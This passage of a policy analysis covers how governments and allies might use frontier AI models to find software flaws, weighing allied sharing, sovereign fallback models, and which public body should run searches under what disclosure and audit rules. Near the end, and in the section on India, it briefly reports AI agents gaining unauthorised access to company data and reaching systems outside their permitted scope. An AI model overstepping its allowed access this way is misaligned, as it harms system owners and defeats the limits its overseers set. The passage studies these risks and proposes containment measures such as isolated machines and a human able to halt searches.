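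Allies must also consider how else the home government uses its early access. The Indian Express article *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. A foreign ministry cannot know whether any flaws the NSA finds this way are in software the ministry runs.

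### Flaws in shared software

Almost every country runs Windows, Linux and the same few browsers, so when somebody reports a flaw in one of these programs, the patch protects every country that installs it. When Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, users in Kenya could install the update as easily as users in California. Keeping a flaw secret protects no country, including the one keeping the secret. The NSA's secret exploit for Windows, for example, ended up disrupting hospitals in England.

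The United States can also benefit from other governments' access. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. An American who owns a MikroTik router is safer because Poland's response team had access to an American model. Anthropic chose many of its June partners because other organisations and governments depend on their code. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

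A simple calculation shows what allies could gain by searching together. If each of n agencies independently finds a share s of the flaws within reach, together they find

1 − (1 − s)^n

If each agency independently found 30% of the flaws, five agencies would find 83% between them and ten would find 97%. But if each kept its findings to itself, every country would still be exposed to the 70% its own agency missed. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because agencies using the same model will often look in the same places. If they all found the same flaws, ten agencies would achieve no more than one. They could reduce the overlap by dividing up the software, with one agency taking routers, for example, and another databases.

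For shared software, then, whether a government reports what it finds matters more than which government searches first. Countries that install patches slowly benefit less, because a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Under the installation model used earlier, a country where half of the remaining unpatched systems update every 30 days has protected 28% of them two weeks after the patch is released. If it takes 90 days for half to update, only 10% are protected by then. An ally that patches slowly needs help with patching more than it needs early access to a model.

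### What nobody abroad will scan

A tax system written for one country has no foreign users, and no foreign agency has permission to search it. Britain's hackathons covered software of this kind. The work does not necessarily require a large staff. According to unwire.hk, the American contractor Booz Allen says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, across 138 code repositories, in 12 days.

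But the country has to be willing to show its code to the model. India's CERT-In has access to Mythos but uses it only on small sets of data in controlled settings, because the model runs on servers the agency does not control. An official told The Indian Express that the agency was wary of exposing sensitive government and infrastructure data. CERT-In had also recently disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian companies' data, and the newspaper reported that the agents were Anthropic's and OpenAI's. India is therefore reluctant to use the model on the systems that nobody else will check.

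Old equipment creates another gap. If the maker of a hospital scanner or a pump controller has gone out of business, no patch will arrive from abroad, so someone nearby has to find the machine and isolate it. Woodward and Rogoyski extend Murphy and Stone's argument about poorly funded organisations to whole countries, which can face better-equipped attackers without being able to adopt the new defences.

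Local languages may matter too. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend adapting open-weight models to languages that the world market neglects, at a cost of a few million dollars each. This would help a model read local manuals, bug reports and fraudulent emails. It is less clear whether it would help find software flaws, since programmers everywhere mostly use the same programming languages.

### Buying, building and keeping a fallback

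In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, RUSI guest contributor Aybars Tuncdogan argues for what he calls an "ambidextrous" strategy. British defenders should use the best foreign tools wherever the code is not too sensitive, while Britain develops its own tools from open-source ones for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. His concerns about relying on foreign suppliers include export controls, prices, the suppliers' own security and the chance that another company buys them.

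He also suggests a British-controlled platform that could run on different models. It would send ordinary code to the strongest commercial model and secret code to one running in Britain, and could switch models if a supplier withdrew. Where possible, organisations would run both the commercial and British tools on the same code and report which flaws the British one missed, so that the government could spend money on fixing those weaknesses. This is a practical way to measure how much Britain depends on outside suppliers, and it would work for other countries too.

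Woodward and Rogoyski give similar advice, based on what independence would require. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. They conclude that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on course to build such models independently.

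Running another developer's open model in domestic data centres is far cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the necessary data centres would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, since a foreign government could shut down a download site or hosted service. They also recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and regularly practising the switch to the fallback. Running a model is harder than downloading its weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3.

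Dependence matters more for some tasks than others. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that sorting alerts, reviewing code and ranking patches often do not need the best model. AISI likewise found that many models scan code about equally well, and open models are only months behind the leaders. A country that lost access to Mythos could therefore still find many of the flaws in its systems. The loss would matter more for judging which flaws the newest models could exploit and for testing its networks against the strongest attacks.

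The June suspension lasted less than three weeks and may never happen again, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. A later case gives them some support. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then changed its mind. If the report is right, even Britain, the ally with the best access, had that access interrupted.

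Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Allies may duplicate American AI for the same reason, but keeping up would be harder because AI models, unlike navigation satellites, can become obsolete within months.

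### Sharing among allies

The security case against giving many governments the strongest models is serious. Every extra user adds to the risk of theft, one careless agency could let a hostile service use the model, and the developer cannot easily tell whether an allied agency is looking for vulnerabilities to fix them or to prepare an attack.

The risk depends on where the model runs. If an ally uses it over the internet, the weights stay with the developer, but the ally has to send its code abroad, which worries India. If the model runs on the ally's own computers, the code stays at home, but the developer has one more copy of the weights to protect. For secret systems, an open-weight model avoids both problems, though it will be some months behind the leading models.

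A tool that returns only results is safer to share than the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the customer receives a list of flaws or suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit. Such products could serve many more countries than direct access can. However, a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, and customers must hand over their code.

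Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sets out two options for middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no leading AI developer. They can align with Washington or Beijing, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or they can coordinate with one another. Chatham House warned on 3 June that alignment guarantees nothing in a crisis, and the directive bore this out nine days later by cutting off allies and rivals alike. Chatham House prefers coordination, through an existing network for sharing information about AI risks that includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. It would add cross-border rapid response teams, groups in which companies and governments exchange warnings, and emergency channels through countries such as Switzerland and Singapore.

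Coordinating cannot give governments a model like Mythos, but it lets them share the work of finding and fixing flaws. ENISA's joint review of software projects was a start. Sharing the work is best done if each agency reports flaws directly to the maintainers and tells its partners only which software it has searched. A shared database of unpatched flaws would carry the same risks as Gold Eagle's, and more intelligence services could read it.

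Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate for continued access to AI models as they would for energy supplies. They propose that producer countries publish their reasons for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, and exempt allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators even when cutting off everyone else. The Commerce Department drew up the list for the 26 June exemption in two weeks, so such a list is possible, but that one covered no allied government.

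In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology and protect ports, energy and computer networks. It mentions no promise of access to models or of shared findings.

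### What China does with its own models

China's leading developers have mostly published their models' weights, so foreign governments get the models on the same day as everyone else. This makes Chinese models the natural fallback for countries that fear another American suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could also restrict later models, for instance if attackers used one against Chinese interests. Washington might restrict access to Chinese models too, since reports in July suggested it was considering limits on those with open weights.

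Much less is known about what the Chinese state does before a release. Tuncdogan notes that the security company 360 has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities, but this is the company's own claim. There is no public evidence that Chinese agencies get a fixed period of first use like the one in the American Order. Even without one, they may learn of many flaws through China's reporting rules.

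China publicly objects to the American approach. Asked about the November declaration, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. In September, the two governments had discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not yet operating, and communication still depended mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

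## Which public body should run the search, and under what rules

A country that searches for flaws, alone or with allies, needs a public body to run the models, check their findings and contact the maintainers. In the United States no single body has this job. CSIS points out that nobody is responsible for securing systems across the whole government, let alone in private companies, and that a patchwork of rules covers the 16 sectors classed as critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 divided the new tasks among the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and others. On 25 November 2026 the White House said it would also move its own cyber staff under two security councils. It gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

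A government could assign the search to an intelligence agency, a civilian cyber agency, an institute that tests AI models, or a programme that pays outsiders to search. None of these can order volunteer maintainers to write a patch, so getting flaws fixed depends largely on whether maintainers trust the body and whether it has enough staff.

### An intelligence agency

The NSA has the strongest technical case for running the search. Finding flaws is already part of its daily work, and it has large data centres. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reported that it was also among the first 40 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Curry (2026) wrote in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* that the agency had tried the model on Microsoft software and compared it with its other tools. The NSA's staff numbers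 and budget are secret. It can issue binding instructions for national security systems, such as classified military networks, but it has no authority over private software companies or electricity suppliers.

The NSA has close ties to offensive work. General Joshua Rudd leads both the agency and Cyber Command, according to The Next Web (2026). In April Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos, although most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems. By June about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly inside the agency, helping it use the model for offensive operations, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRepublic said it was unclear whether the NSA had used the model in live operations. If these reports are right, the NSA received the model through a defensive programme and soon turned it to offensive work as well. A maintainer who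 gets a report from such an agency can't tell what the agency has left out.

Britain has only partly solved this problem. The NCSC has its own name and publishes its own advice, so companies can work with it without dealing directly with spies, but it is still part of GCHQ. It can advise companies to patch but cannot order them to. Britain publishes a single combined budget for its three intelligence agencies, so it is hard for outsiders to see how much goes to defence.

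### A civilian cyber agency

CISA has no offensive mission. In *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, Bhakta (2026) writes that a 2018 law made it responsible for protecting federal networks, coordinating responses to attacks and securing critical infrastructure. Its directives bind civilian agencies, and since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable infrastructure equipment. Companies can otherwise ignore its advice.

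CISA's main weakness is a shortage of staff. It had 2,389 employees in January 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. Figures cited at a congressional hearing on 19 November showed that it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than when Trump took office. Bhakta reports that those who left included members of its red teams, who imitate attackers to find weaknesses. A search programme would need those skills. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces the cuts partly to Trump's frustration with a former director, Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Some of the remaining staff reportedly had to move to immigration enforcement.

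In the spring the administration asked Congress to cut the agency further, but published figures for the cut differ. MeriTalk and Cybersecurity Dive report a cut of $386 million and 867 positions, which would leave 2,865 positions. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) reports that the budget would fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, which is a cut of about $500 million rather than the $707 million in its title. The reports probably use different baselines.

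The request would leave CISA with 2,865 positions, nearly 500 more than the number of people it employed in January, so many of the posts to be cut were probably already empty. But the request would also eliminate 120 of the 145 positions in the office that manages partnerships, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would shrink the nationwide force of security advisers. These are the staff who would tell a small power company about a dangerous flaw.

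CISA has since begun hiring again. In June the homeland security secretary said the agency probably needed around 600 more people and might take a year to find them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. By September about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that by late November the agency had waived its hiring limits and added more than 200 people, with over 400 more expected. Even if all the expected hires join and nobody leaves, CISA will have several hundred fewer employees than in January 2025.

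### A testing institute

Evaluators get to use new models before almost anyone else, often without safeguards, and they know how to run them. The American testing centre, CAISI, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October. Like Britain's AISI, it has no power over software owners and needs developers' consent to access their models.

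CAISI is very small. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so $10 million would in principle buy 500 such searches, but the centre also has to run its evaluations and pay people to check any findings. It lacks computing power as well as people. In the June settlement over its export controls, Anthropic promised computing power for government tests, so the centre may depend on a company whose models it evaluates. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

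The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The Associated Press later found that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. In June a House committee passed a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*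 (2026). Such a law would make it harder for the White House to redirect the centre's work informally.

Even with more money, a testing institute would not be the obvious body to run a search, because its staff normally deal with AI developers and have few contacts among software maintainers or power companies. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give the American centre a supporting role, helping CISA choose which AI tools agencies should use to find and repair flaws.

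### A programme that pays others

Through its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA paid outside teams to search for flaws and got them to publish their tools. DARPA employs only a few hundred people because universities and companies do the research it funds. It has no authority over software owners, but it can attach conditions to its money, such as a deadline for reporting a flaw. The teams can buy any model on sale or accept credits from AI developers. Some maintainers may be put off because DARPA is part of the Pentagon, a problem a civilian fund would avoid. Germany has had such a fund since 2022, now called the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays people to maintain open-source software that others depend on.

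The main drawback is that research programmes end, while programmers keep changing the code. CSIS proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a more permanent body that works for the government under a long-term contract. It would mainly manage data on cyberattacks, but CSIS says it could also coordinate researchers and patches. CERT/CC is already part of such a centre, which the Pentagon sponsors at Carnegie Mellon.

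A fund that pays only for detection would add to maintainers' backlog. The June White House order directed the budget office to look for existing grant money for applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities.

| | Intelligence agency | Civilian cyber agency | Testing institute | Funded programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | NSA, GCHQ with the NCSC | CISA | CAISSI, AISI | DARPA, open-source funds |
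| Main job | Foreign intelligence, protecting secret systems | Protecting civilian networks and infrastructure | Measuring what AI models can do | Paying outside teams |
| Power over software owners | NSA: national security systems only. NCSC: advice | Orders to federal civilian agencies | None | Conditions in contracts |
| Staff and budget | Mostly secret | 2,389 staff in January 2026, budget of $2.4 to $2.9 billion | $10 million (US), about $80 million (UK) | Few staff, budget set for each programme |
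| Models and computing | Early access to Mythos, own data centres | No Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Access before release, US centre short of computing | Bought or donated |
| Ties to offence | Direct | None of its own | Cooperates with intelligence agencies | DARPA: part of the Pentagon. Civilian fund: none |

### One flaw, four finders

Suppose a model finds a flaw in an open-source library that decodes messages between a power company's control room and its substations. A malformed message would let an attacker run commands on the equipment. Two volunteers maintain the library, and several manufacturers build it into their products.

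Suppose the volunteers need 20 days to write a fix and the manufacturers need another 30 to add it. CIP-007, a mandatory reliability standard, then gives large American power companies up to 35 days to evaluate the patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. If they all choose to install it, the last of them will be protected 120 days after the volunteers first hear of the flaw.

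If the NSA finds the flaw, the equities process determines whether anyone tells the volunteers. If no agency objects, the volunteers could hear in about 18 days, and the last power company would be protected around day 138. If any agency on the board objects, they might wait 65 days, and the last company would be protected around day 185. A majority of the board can also decide to keep the flaw secret. The NSA has the skill to draft a patch, but the volunteers would still have to check and release it. In the meantime, the board could let officials warn selected power companies without revealing the flaw.

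CISA could tell the volunteers within a day through CERT/CC, so the last company would be protected around day 121. The volunteers would write the fix and keep it private until the manufacturers were ready on day 51. CERT/CC's standard policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, which would be day 46, so it would have to grant a short extension or publish while the equipment was still exposed. CISA could advise power companies to disconnect the affected equipment from outside networks until it was fixed. CISA might have to go through the equities process first, because the charter's exemption for researchers' findings may not cover a government's own search.

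A testing institute would probably find the flaw by accident, while measuring an unreleased model on real software. It would not write the fix itself and would have to report the flaw to CISA or, in Britain, the NCSC. Its agreement with the model's developer might delay that report. If the confidentiality terms held until the end of a 30-day review, the last company would be protected on day 150, when attackers catch up under the 150-day head start used earlier.

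Something similar happened recently in cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that on 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat, but they did not name the affected systems. Withholding the names may be sensible while there is no fix, but a power company that received a similar warning about the library would not know which equipment to isolate.

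A team working under a public contract could tell the volunteers on the first day and send a tested patch with the report. If that halved the time they needed, the last company would be protected around day 111. The contract could include payment for the volunteers to check the patch and a limit on how long they and the team could agree to delay publication. But the team would not know which power companies used the library, or whether a foreign state was already exploiting the flaw.

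The best arrangement for this flaw would be a paid team that searches the library and helps repair it, while CISA warns the operators. The NSA could say whether anyone is using the flaw but would have no vote on disclosure. However, installing the patch takes up to 70 of the 120 days no matter who finds the flaw, and attackers can study the patch as soon as it is public. CISA's advisers might save more time by helping power companies install it than the government could by changing who does the search.

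### Rules for whoever does the work

Rules can make up for some of an agency's weaknesses, but rules set by executive order may not last. CSIS wants a law that sets out each agency's long-term role.

To prevent hoarding, CSIS proposes that the government keep no flaw found during the pre-release review for intelligence use. It argues that Chinese models are close enough behind that a rival could find the same flaw within months, so the government should use its lead to make repairs. This argument is less convincing for equipment that only a foreign military uses. A stricter rule would bar anyone who works on attacks from running the search or reading its unpatched findings. The search would then lose some of the government's best specialists, and spies might lose access to some targets.

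An agency may take months to report a flaw even if it has not decided to keep it secret. Two default deadlines would address this, one of a day or two for telling the maintainer and a longer one, such as the customary 90 days, for publishing the flaw. Publication before a fix is ready puts users at risk, so maintainers, but not intelligence agencies, should be able to ask for an extension.

A secret programme can publish totals to answer the objection that outsiders cannot tell whether it protects anyone. CSIS suggests that its proposed research centre publish trends every quarter. For a search programme, the useful numbers are how many serious flaws it found, reported and kept secret, how many of those flaws maintainers have patched, and how long the oldest has gone unpatched. The number kept secret might reveal something about American capabilities to foreign governments. An agency judged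 by how many flaws it reports would also be tempted to send maintainers trivial ones.

Somebody outside the agency has to check that its totals are true. If the agency improperly withholds 2% of its findings, an auditor who examines 100 records at random has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one that was improperly withheld. This works only if the records are complete, so the software that runs the model should log each finding automatically, before anyone can decide to leave it out.

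In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could do the auditing. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that House Democrats have already asked the office to study CISA's staff cuts. Audits take up the time of people with security clearance and let more people see unpatched flaws. Auditors could reduce the danger by waiting until a flaw is patched, but they would then never see the flaws the agency kept secret, so they need access to those as well.

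An end date for any exclusive period addresses the complaint that other defenders have to wait, and the fear that a temporary privilege will become permanent. CSIS supports the 30-day limit and wants a high bar for any longer delay to a release. The review is voluntary under the Order, but CSIS would make it compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Google's charitable arm funded the CSIS paper, and a short review suits Google, though the paper also argues that a longer one would undercut the benefits of releasing a new model. The drawback of an end date is that an agency may run out of time during a difficult search, though it could limit the loss by handing its unfinished work to the software's maker.

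Searches of live systems need the tightest limits. In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside their permitted scope. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* that former officials and security experts warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks. An agency should therefore search a copy of the software on an isolated machine whenever it can. Before it searches a live system, it should have the owner's written consent, a list of permitted addresses that the network enforces, and a person watching who can stop the search.

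These limits reduce the risk of accidents and keep the government from entering private computers without permission, but they also cause the search to miss some flaws. Testing a copy of a program does not reveal configuration mistakes in the networks that use it, and a power company's old controllers may behave differently from anything in a laboratory. Finding those problems requires permission from each operator, and CISA may not have enough regional staff to ask thousands of them.
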